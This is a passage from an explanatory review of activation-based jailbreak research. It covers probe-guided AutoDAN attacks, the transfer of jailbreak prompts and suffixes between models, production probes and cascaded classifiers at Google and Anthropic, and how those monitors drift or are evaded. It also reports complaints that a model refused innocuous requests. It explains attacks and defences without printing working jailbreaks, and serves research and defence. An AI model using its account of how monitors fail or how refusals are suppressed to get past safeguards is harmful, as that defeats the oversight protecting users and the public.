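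Next they used the probes in AutoDAN, an existing attack that rewords a handwritten jailbreak template. AutoDAN normally scores each version by how likely it makes the model to begin with a compliant reply. The modified attack instead uses the probe's estimate of whether the model will refuse, which saves time because most versions need to pass through only part of the model.

| Model | Template alone | Ordinary AutoDAN | Guided by a probe |
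|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34% | 100% | 92–100% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 4% | 87% | 82–96% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0% | 89% | 28–82% |

The ranges cover two probe designs at several layers. On the largest model, the attacks that read an early layer other than the first took 60% to 72% less time per round than ordinary AutoDAN, but their success rates were 7 to 10 points lower.

As a control, the researchers reversed the objective so that the search favoured prompts the probe rated as *more* likely to be refused. If the probe had been steering the search, the success rate should have collapsed, but it stayed at 90% to 99% on the Llama model and 89% to 92% on the smaller Qwen. On these two models, the rewording evidently accounted for nearly all of the success. The probe mainly contributed a score that took little compute, and a random score might have worked as well.

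Collu and colleagues report the reversal only for the two smaller models. For the largest, there is indirect evidence that guidance mattered. The search succeeded on only 28% to 32% of requests when guided by probes at the model's first layer, but on 73% to 82% when guided by probes at deeper layers. The probes' accuracy had not predicted this difference, since they classified prompts about equally well at most depths. A reversed run on the 27-billion-parameter model would be better evidence. LatentBreak needs the same control. Its comparison shows that activations are a better guide than outputs, but nobody has tested it with a random or reversed guide.

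### Why text can travel and edits mostly can't

Elhage and colleagues observed that one can rotate a model's whole activation space without changing its behaviour. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) work out what this implies for the transfer of attacks between models, using a simple network whose output is w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the activation for an input x. A second network has the activation Q⁻¹φ(x) and reads it with the direction Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and an attack on the input, such as a reworded prompt, must work equally well on both.

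By contrast, an attack that adds a vector δ to the activation changes the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ). For example, if w = (1, 0) and δ = (−2, 0), the first output falls by 2. If Q is a quarter turn, Qδ is perpendicular to w, so the second output does not change. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the change in the second output is on average about √(2/(πH)) times the size of the change in the first, and is equally likely to have the same sign or the opposite one. With 4,096 dimensions, that ratio is around 1.2%.

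Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, so they also ran experiments. They optimised "soft prompts", which are sequences of vectors fed to a model in place of word vectors. These can jailbreak the model they were made for, but they mostly failed on other models of the same width. They did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, which had been fine-tuned to different degrees on different data but whose activations had stayed closely aligned. The optimisation was erratic from run to run, which limits what one can conclude. Xu and colleagues had earlier reported that activation edits sometimes transferred between open models, but they counted an edit as successful if the output contained no refusal phrases, which can also happen when the edit has broken the model.

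The failure of edits to transfer between models hardly matters for refusal. Editing a model requires write access to it, and anyone who has that can compute the model's own refusal direction. Transfer matters for prompts because they can be used without write access.

Jailbreak prompts transfer between models, but unevenly. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) gave more than 10,000 jailbreak prompts to each of 20 open models. How well a prompt worked on one model and how similar that model's activations were to another's predicted whether the prompt would work on the other. They measured similarity by whether both models place the same harmless prompts close together. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, but it varied a good deal between dissimilar ones. Training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless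 requests made the pair more similar and increased transfer, so a model's ordinary answers can help an attacker build a stand-in for it. Angell and colleagues conclude that providers need safeguards outside the model. They also warn that weak judges of jailbreak success overstate transfer.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) studied nonsense strings that attackers append to a request, using 10,000 strings for each of four models. A string was more likely to work on a request it was not made for if it pushed the activation further away from the refusal direction. Strings made on Llama 3.2 worked better on a Qwen model than the other way round, which fits the idea that prompts able to beat a well-defended model will also beat a weaker one. The refusal direction also helped slightly in the search for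 new strings. Rewarding the search for pushing activations away from that direction raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1% at best, and too large a reward lowered it.

### Transfer of prompts chosen by activations

None of this tests whether a prompt fitted to one model's activations also works on other models. Mura and colleagues did not test this for LatentBreak. Collu and colleagues tested transfer among their three models, with 100 requests per test.

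| Prompt found on, then sent to | Template alone | Ordinary AutoDAN | Guided by a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, then Qwen 4B | 4% | 34% | 17–49% |
| Llama 3B, then Qwen 27B | 0% | 15% | 7–30% |
| Qwen 4B, then Llama 3B | 34% | 61% | 41–81% |
| Qwen 4B, then Qwen 27B | 0% | 15% | 10–38% |
| Qwen 27B, then Llama 3B | 34% | 66% | 32–74% |
| Qwen 27B, then Qwen 4B | 4% | 27% | 4–50% |

These prompts transfer, and for every pair the best probe-guided version beat ordinary AutoDAN. But the worst version always did worse than AutoDAN, and an attacker would not know in advance which version was best. The wide ranges come mostly from which layer the probe read. Intermediate layers often did best, and the researchers suggest this may be because their features are less specific to one model. Some of the success on the Llama model also comes from the template, which works on a third of the requests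 without any search.

All three targets are small or medium-sized open models. Only Xu and colleagues tested a closed model, sending prompts found on Llama 2 13B to an April 2024 version of GPT-4. GPT-4 gave useful answers to 60% of the AdvBench requests but only 22% of the StrongREJECT ones. With prompts from ordinary AutoDAN, the figures were 24% and 16%. Each set had 50 requests, so the AdvBench gap is convincing, but the StrongREJECT gap is only three requests. The researchers say they can't explain in depth when and why such attacks transfer, and results on GPT-4 from 2024 are a poor guide to the closed models of late 2026.

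A private model built on public weights falls somewhere between these cases. Many companies fine-tune an open model and offer the result only through an API, so an attacker can read the parent's activations but not those of the fine-tuned model. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained probes on the parent's activations to predict whether a jailbreak would also work on a fine-tuned descendant that was not used to train the probes. For descendants of Llama 2 7B, the predictions were right about 75% of the time or more when the probes used deeper layers. This agrees with the soft-prompt result of Gupta and colleagues, in which fine-tuning left the activations of related models closely aligned. If the parent is public, keeping the fine-tuned weights secret may therefore conceal less than a company expects.

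## The case that reading favours the defender

LatentBreak and similar attacks involve a new search for each request, often on a different model from the one under attack. The company that hosts the target, by contrast, computes the activations for every request anyway, and it can train a probe once and use it to score every request before the user gets an answer. When a score is high, the company can block the request, run a slower check or hand the conversation to a weaker model. Reading activations therefore seems to help the host more than an attacker, who can't see a closed model's activations.

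A large part of the argument is that a probe needs little extra computation, because it reuses numbers that the main model has already computed. A host could instead have a second language model read every conversation, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated in 2025 that screening a larger model with one of its smaller ones raised running costs by about 25%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

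### From activations to a decision

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The host runs the model on a prompt and collects the activation xⱼ of each token j at one layer near the middle. The simplest probe scores each token with the same kind of weighted sum that Xu and colleagues used to guide their attacks,

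sⱼ = w·xⱼ + b

and averages these scores over the prompt. If the average exceeds a threshold, the host responds.

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens works badly on long prompts because a short harmful request has little effect on the average. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains a 10-token harmful request and the rest is ordinary code. If the 10 harmful tokens score 3 each and the other 990 score −1, the average is (30 − 990) / 1,000 = −0.96, and a probe with a threshold of 0 lets the prompt through. The probe can instead average over every run of 10 consecutive tokens and keep the highest result, which here is 3. But a long prompt contains many such runs, and a single harmless one that scores above the threshold causes a false alarm.

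Cunningham and colleagues also score the model's answer while the model is writing it. Their probe updates a running average after each token, so the host can stop an answer partway through. Scoring partial answers makes training harder, because the labels apply to whole exchanges and a harmful exchange often begins innocently. Ordinary training would push the probe to score those openings highly. The researchers therefore give most weight in training to the parts of an exchange that the probe already scores highest, and they average scores over 16 tokens to limit the effect of a single spike.

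### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose a host receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A probe that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged requests are harmful. Catching all 100 would barely change that proportion. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.05% would cut the false alarms to about 500, but only about 15% of the flagged requests would be harmful.

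A second check can achieve this with fewer resources than a better probe. Suppose the host sets the probe's threshold low, so that it flags 95 of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, and sends everything flagged to a language model. If that model confirms 90 of the 95 and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless requests it receives, the host again gets 90 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, but the language model has read only a twentieth of the traffic. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use this arrangement, which is called a cascade.

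### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash and focused on cyberattacks because harmful requests in that field closely resemble defenders' everyday work. When setting thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security question.

The table compares a simple averaging probe with the design the researchers selected, which uses short runs of tokens and learns how much weight to give each token. The last column shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to classify the prompt.

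| Type of error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
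| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the simple probe missed nearly every attack in them. The selected probe missed 3% of the attacks, even though it was trained only on short prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

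The researchers also combine all the errors into one weighted figure, which was 2.64% for the selected probe, 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. These low totals mostly reflect performance on ordinary traffic. The probe still missed a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and two-fifths of the disguised ones. The strongest argument for the probe is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers. A cascade that passed about 8% of prompts from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either method alone, although the uncertainties are wide enough to put the ranking in doubt.

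Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Their study covers only what users send, so it doesn't show how well a probe would detect a harmful answer as the model writes it.

### Anthropic's two-stage system

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* covers both sides of the conversation. It is aimed at requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a separate language model reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two results:

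final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3, for example, give −0.25, so a confident classifier can overrule the probe.

Combining a probe with a text classifier works better than combining two text classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe that reads all layers on about 7,000 saved exchanges from people hired to attack the system. It let through about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly as few as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifier did, but this matters less when a flag only triggers a second check.

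The researchers compared four systems. The first checks questions and answers separately, the second checks each answer together with its question, the third adds a first stage that takes little compute, and the fourth uses the probe as that first stage. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

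| System | Computing cost, with the first system as 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Joint check | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Joint check in two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to computation if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. The gain in security is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also guarded different models. One discovery in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks is too few to establish the researchers' conclusion that the final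 system is the most robust of the four, though it may well be.

The refusal rate comes from a "shadow deployment" on Sonnet 4.5 traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. A shadow system normally scores live traffic without acting on it. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. In a million exchanges, that is about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. Anthropic compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% it reported for its original classifiers. The other systems in the table are a closer comparison, and two of them refused slightly less.

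Anthropic had put the same design into general use by June 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a probe that screens all of Fable 5's traffic for harmful cyber use and a trained classifier that makes the final decision together with the probe. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, a test of writing software exploits, but only after 27 turns on average, so the model could do some of the work first.

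Nobody tried to hide the purpose of those attempts. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports on harder tests. Anthropic's automated attackers, which could back up and retry after a block, succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards for single questions within hours. It extended the method to some multi-step tasks in about two days, but not to long tasks in full. The institute warns against using those times to measure how robust the safeguards are, because it had to adapt its methods in a short testing period.

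Security researchers also complained about false alarms. One at IBM reported that Fable 5 rejected requests as innocuous as reading a blog post. Anthropic says its cyber safeguards deliberately block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones, and that it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It also says it knowingly launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. Google's weighting, by contrast, treats false alarms on ordinary traffic as the worse error. The right threshold depends on how much damage a missed request could do and on what happens to people flagged by mistake, who in Fable 5's case usually still get an answer from a weaker model.

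### Reusing a probe on a successor

Companies replace their models often, and training a new probe each time takes labelled prompts and work. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether an old probe still works on a newer model. He trained probes on four base models, using 450 prompts from XSTest, a collection whose harmless prompts deliberately contain alarming words. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model, which is trained on text written by a stronger model.

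His main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probes had AUCs between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models. On the successors, the AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, so the probes ranked prompts about as well as before.

On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, even though the direction from harmless to harmful prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Under simple assumptions, a probe keeps a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, which is 87% for 30 degrees. Part of the rotation was probably perpendicular to the probes' weights, so it didn't affect their scores.

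The same probes did much worse at telling harmful requests from ones that only sound harmful. Tsatsos tested them on OR-Bench, which was not used in training. With the default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 59% to 81% of its toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. On the distilled successors, the false alarm rate for these benign prompts rose to between 38% and 68%. For ordinary instructions, it was at most 3%.

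This suggests that a probe may partly detect alarming vocabulary, which a much simpler program could do without access to activations. Tsatsos checked this by training a classifier on the text alone. Its AUC was 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes, and 0.640 on OR-Bench, where the probes ranged from 0.669 to 0.840. On one of the four models, then, reading the activations raised the OR-Bench AUC by only 0.029.

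A defender of probes can reply that these were basic probes, trained on a few hundred prompts and used with an untuned threshold. Google trained its selected probe on data that included many harmless security questions, and it wrongly flagged 6.7% of new ones. The two figures come from different subjects and test sets, but they suggest that training on difficult harmless examples helps.

### Thresholds that drift

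A threshold that works on one set of prompts can fail on another. Tsatsos chose a threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

A probe's threshold can also fail when the prompts stay the same and the model changes. Suppose three harmless prompts score 0, 1 and 2, two harmful ones score 4 and 5, and the threshold is 3. If an update adds 2 to every score, the ranking is still perfect and the AUC is still 1, but two of the three harmless prompts now reach the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) looked for this in 18 comparisons covering 16 public model updates. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update and kept it fixed afterward. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 comparisons and fell by half or more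 in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison, so a host that monitored only the AUC would have missed these shifts.

When a model update shifts a probe's false-positive rate, the host can correct it with little work. The host keeps a set of harmless prompts, scores them with the new model and moves the threshold until the probe flags 1% of them again. In the nine comparisons from the first phase of the study, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target without new labels. The stored prompts need protection, because when the researchers contaminated 1% of them, the reset probes caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A company that trains its own model can also retrain the probe before each release, but a business that adds a probe to somebody else's model may not know when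 an update is coming.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typos can also mislead a probe that reads only one position, because they shift the activations at the affected token. The shift fades quickly over later tokens. Adding a short text that the user never sees, and reading the activations there, closed 95% of the performance gap the typos caused.

### Evasion, and requests the host can't see

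Attackers can evade probes, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence. Anthropic argues that internal representations are harder to manipulate than a model's output, but its case for the whole system depends more on combining several defences. An attacker has to get past the model's own refusals, the probe and the classifier with the same prompt, and the host can still review conversations afterwards.

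For that review, a host can also have the model assess itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, the model gets a short hidden instruction to say whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request. The model has already processed the conversation, so this takes little extra compute. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. Those percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so probes are not the only way for a host to make use of its access to the model.

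However, the host can't always review past conversations, because some business customers have agreements under which it stores none of them. A probe can still score each request as it arrives, but the host can't look back for misuse that someone has split across many innocent-looking requests. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic began a public test of a separate system for such customers, which looks for this kind of misuse while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

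### A probe protects a service

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public with the probe and classifier switched on, and Mythos 5 to selected partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. The protection is therefore part of Anthropic's service, and anyone who obtained the weights could run them without it. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* likewise classes monitoring as a deployment-level measure, separate from changes to the model's training.

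A defender can still read a model's activations after somebody has edited out its refusals. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, found that jailbreak prompts and harmless ones produce distinguishable activation patterns in several open models. They collected activations for many prompts, reduced them to a small number of shared patterns and trained a classifier on how strongly each prompt expressed each pattern. They then took an abliterated version of Llama 3.1 8B, which no longer had refusals of its own, and skipped the layers where the classifier's signal was strong. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts.

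Skipping layers changes the computation, so this defence needs write access as well as read access. A company hosting an edited model could use the defence to restore some protection. But someone who downloaded the edited model to avoid refusals has no reason to install this defence or any probe. Developers who release weights have to look for protection they can train into the model itself.

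## Does an edit that works show that a prompt would work?

A company that keeps its model's weights secret can still edit the activations of its own copy. If it removes the refusal direction and the model begins to answer harmful requests, the company learns that the model is still able to answer them. Researchers disagree about whether it also learns anything about what customers, who can only send prompts, could get the model to do.

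Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue that an edit's success is not evidence that a prompt would succeed. They prove that steering a model by adding a vector to its activations almost always puts it in a state that no prompt can produce. Che and colleagues see more value in edits. They attacked dozens of models with both prompts and tampering, and found that the tampering results helped predict how well the prompts would do.

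### Why no prompt reaches the edited state

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, and surjective if every possible output comes from some input. Doubling whole numbers is injective, but it isn't surjective because no whole number doubles to 3. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that the function from prompts to activations is injective in a typical transformer, so two different prompts never produce exactly the same activations. Mishra and colleagues ask whether it is also surjective, in the sense that any activations created by steering could also be produced by some prompt.

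The intuition for the answer comes from counting. A prompt is a string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the set of all possible prompts is countable, meaning they could be written in a list, possibly an infinite one. Activations are points in a continuous space, which has too many points to fit in even an infinite list.

Suppose a toy model's activation is a single number, and its 1,000 possible prompts produce 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. One prompt produces 0.8, and an edit subtracts a random amount between 0 and 0.5 from it, so the result can be any number from 0.3 to 0.8. Prompts produce only about 500 of those infinitely many numbers, so the chance that the edited activation exactly matches one a prompt produces is zero.

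Real steering vectors aren't random, however. Researchers compute them from the model's own activations, so the vector and the activations both depend on the same weights and might conspire to produce a match. The proof has to rule this out. For a steered prompt s and any other prompt s′, it considers the squared distance between the two states,

g(θ) = ‖x(s) + v − x(s′)‖²

where θ stands for the weights, v is the steering vector, x(s) is the activation that s produces (including the effects of steering on earlier tokens) and x(s′) is the ordinary activation for s′. The states match only if g is zero. Transformers with smooth internal functions make g a real-analytic function of the weights, and such a function can't be zero throughout a region unless it is zero everywhere. Mishra and colleagues therefore need to construct only one set of weights for which g isn't zero. The weights that produce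 a match then have no volume in the space of all possible weights, and a model that starts from random weights has zero probability of hitting them. The injectivity paper supplies the argument that a finite amount of training preserves this. Because prompts are countable, adding up the zero probabilities for all of them still gives zero.

The proof also assumes that the steering vector is computed from two sets of at least two prompts each, and that the prompts vary in length and wording. With one prompt in each set, the vector could be exactly x(s′) − x(s), and adding it to x(s) would give x(s′). Someone could choose such a vector deliberately, but Mishra and colleagues show that the two runs would then diverge at the next token.

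Their definition covers adding the same vector at every token, whereas directional ablation subtracts a different amount from each. The reasoning probably extends to ablation, because ablation sets the component along the refusal direction to exactly zero, which an ordinary prompt would do only by coincidence.

### Near misses and rounding

The theorem rules out an exact match, but an attacker doesn't need one. In the toy model, every edited activation lies within 0.0005 of some prompt's activation. If the model refuses above 0.5 and answers below it, an edit that lands on 0.31416 gets an answer, and so does the prompt at 0.314. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work how close prompts can come to steered states.

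The theorem also applies to edits that do nothing useful. Adding a vector a billionth as long as the usual one would put the model in a state that no prompt produces, but the model would almost certainly write the same words as before. So the fact that no prompt produces a state can't explain why an edit suppresses refusal, and it can't show that no prompt would suppress it.

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real computers round their numbers, so the theorem describes an idealised machine. An activation made of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts exceeds this once prompts reach roughly 3,900 tokens, so some long prompts must share a final activation. This doesn't show that any prompt produces the same state as a particular edited model.

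In practice, such collisions seem to be rare. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* found none among the prompts it tested, even after quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) rounded the activations instead, and found no collisions at 8 bits and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Mishra and colleagues repeated their experiments on a 4-bit model with similar results, though they say their theory doesn't cover that case.

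### The same behaviour from a different state

Those experiments used three open models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers steered 10 harmful requests away from refusal and another 10 prompts towards an "evil" persona. They then tried to reconstruct a prompt from the activations. Their procedure tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that matches, and moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but failed at the first token every time on steered activations.

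The researchers then made the procedure accept the nearest token whenever it found no match. It usually returned the original prompt, and the model responded as it normally would, refusing if the request was harmful. So the nearest state that a prompt could reach was usually one in which the model still refused.

This procedure considers only prompts of the same length as the original, so Mishra and colleagues also tried much longer ones. They used a known type of jailbreak, which puts examples of answered harmful requests before the real request, with up to 64 examples. With 32 or 64, the small Llama model often stopped refusing. But its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew, and the researchers conclude that steering and this jailbreak work by different mechanisms.

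That conclusion may go too far, because it rests on the total distance between activations, and a long prompt changes many things unrelated to refusal. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the model refuses if the first is above 0.5. A harmful request produces (1, 0), and the edit moves it to (0, 0). A longer prompt produces (0.1, 4). The model answers the longer prompt even though its activation is about 4 units from the edited state, and refuses the original request, which is only 1 unit away. Comparing only the components along the refusal direction would better test whether a prompt and an edit suppress refusal in the same way.

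Mishra and colleagues then compared steering with a simple attack that forces the model's reply to begin with an agreeable word. They ran both on 572 harmful requests and counted the replies that contained no stock refusal phrases.

| Model | No attack | Forced opening | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
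| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, hardened | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

The hardened model was trained with latent adversarial training, in which a model learns to keep refusing while the trainer disturbs its activations. Steering still worked on it, but forcing the opening of its reply never did. This is the paper's best evidence that an edit can succeed where an attack without write access fails.

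Phrase matching makes the figures unreliable, as the high rates without any attack suggest. The forced opening is also an odd substitute for a prompt, because a person using an ordinary chat window can't usually write the first word of the model's reply. A model that resists one simple attack may also fail against a better one. Che and colleagues studied nine versions of Llama 3 8B, including one hardened by the same method, and report that attackers could jailbreak all the safety-tuned versions, most easily by fine-tuning or with a prompt attack spread over several turns.

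### Tampering as a forecast of prompt attacks

Che and colleagues point out that testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^102 possible strings of 20 tokens. The worst behaviour testers find is therefore a lower bound on the worst that a prompt could cause. Che and colleagues propose testing models with attacks stronger than a customer could carry out, much as engineers design buildings to withstand several times the load they expect.

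Most of their evidence concerns unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model instead of training it to refuse. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B forget hazardous biology and saved eight versions at different stages of each method. Adding one public model brought the total to 65. They attacked each version in 11 ways and measured how much its accuracy rose on a multiple-choice biology test. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would give about 25%.

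Five of the attacks were prompts, and the other six tampered with the model. Of those six, one added a perturbation to the vectors that represent the input words, one perturbed activations at a single layer, one deleted 15% of the weights, and three fine-tuned the model on harmless or biological text. The researchers optimised both perturbations, within a size limit, to bring back the forgotten answers. A refusal direction is instead computed as a difference between two averages, so these results don't show what removing one would do.

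The table shows test scores for the five unlearning methods that best balance removing the knowledge with preserving the model's other abilities.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
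| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |

Cautious estimates came mainly from fine-tuning. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning on biological text did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied an attack and kept its details from most of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 models.

A single fine-tuning step on 64 extracts from non-hazardous biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The models could hardly have learned the hazardous biology from those extracts, so they must still have had the knowledge.

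These estimates are so cautious that they are a poor guide to the size of the risk from prompts. In the table, prompts recovered between 1 and 14 points, and tampering recovered between 31 and 47. The estimates are also a poor guide to which methods best resist prompts. Random misdirection resisted tampering best but was second worst against prompts. Five methods are too few to establish a pattern, but a developer who chose among them by their resistance to tampering might have picked the wrong one for a chatbot.

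Other kinds of tampering were better predictors. The gains from both perturbations, from deleting weights and from fine-tuning on harmless text correlated positively with the gains from prompts. Prompt attacks generally correlated more strongly with one another (0.78 to 0.97) than with tampering attacks. But when Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the success of the strongest prompt attack, the correlation rose from 0.77 with prompts alone to 0.83 with tampering included. Including tampering didn't consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack's success.

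The 65 models are not fully independent, because 64 of them are snapshots from eight training runs. If a snapshot has forgotten very little, no attack can recover much from it, and this alone would make the attacks appear to agree. Che and colleagues reduced this problem by giving more weight to models in which unlearning had worked, and they treat their significance figures only as a rough guide. Correlations with the institute's hidden attack were weaker. The researchers name deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text as attacks that still correlated clearly with it, but they do not name perturbing activations, the attack most like the edits that suppress refusal.

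For refusal, the evidence comes from nine versions of Llama 3 8B. Developers had trained eight to refuse robustly and one to comply with everything. Fine-tuning beat the best of five prompt attacks on every model except the compliant one. However, the researchers found no clear correlation between how well tampering worked and how well those prompt attacks worked, which they attributed to having only nine models. Tampering success did correlate with the success of Cascade, a commercial attack that spreads prompts over several turns. But tampering did not generally do better than Cascade, the strongest prompt attack in the study, so it did not give a cautious estimate of the risk from that attack.

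### Inputs built to imitate an edit

A more direct way to connect the two kinds of attack is to look for a prompt that has the same effect as a given edit. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) used a program to search for text to add to a request that would bring a model's activations close to those of an edited copy. He tried this with an edit that makes models answer in German and one that suppresses refusal.

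The added text imitated the German edit closely. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, the edit produced German answers to 90% of prompts, and the text did so for 87%. The refusal edit was harder to imitate. According to the HarmBench judge, the edit got harmful answers to only half of the requests and the added text to about a quarter, but there were only 22 requests, so the size of this gap is uncertain. The edit's low rate may be partly because Akar applied it at just a few positions before the answer. By phrase matching, the text succeeded on about 90% of requests, so many replies must have avoided the usual refusals without giving harmful help.

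Akar also found that an input could closely match the edited activations and still fail to get a harmful answer. This fits the earlier observation that the prompt nearest to a steered state is often the original request, which the model refuses. In both cases, the activations were close overall but differed in a way that affected the model's answer.

Imitating the edit was not clearly the best way to get past refusal either. A conventional search, which ignores the edit and looks for text that makes the model begin its reply agreeably, did worse than imitation on one model and better on another. The text found by imitation also worked poorly on other models, while the German text often worked well on them.

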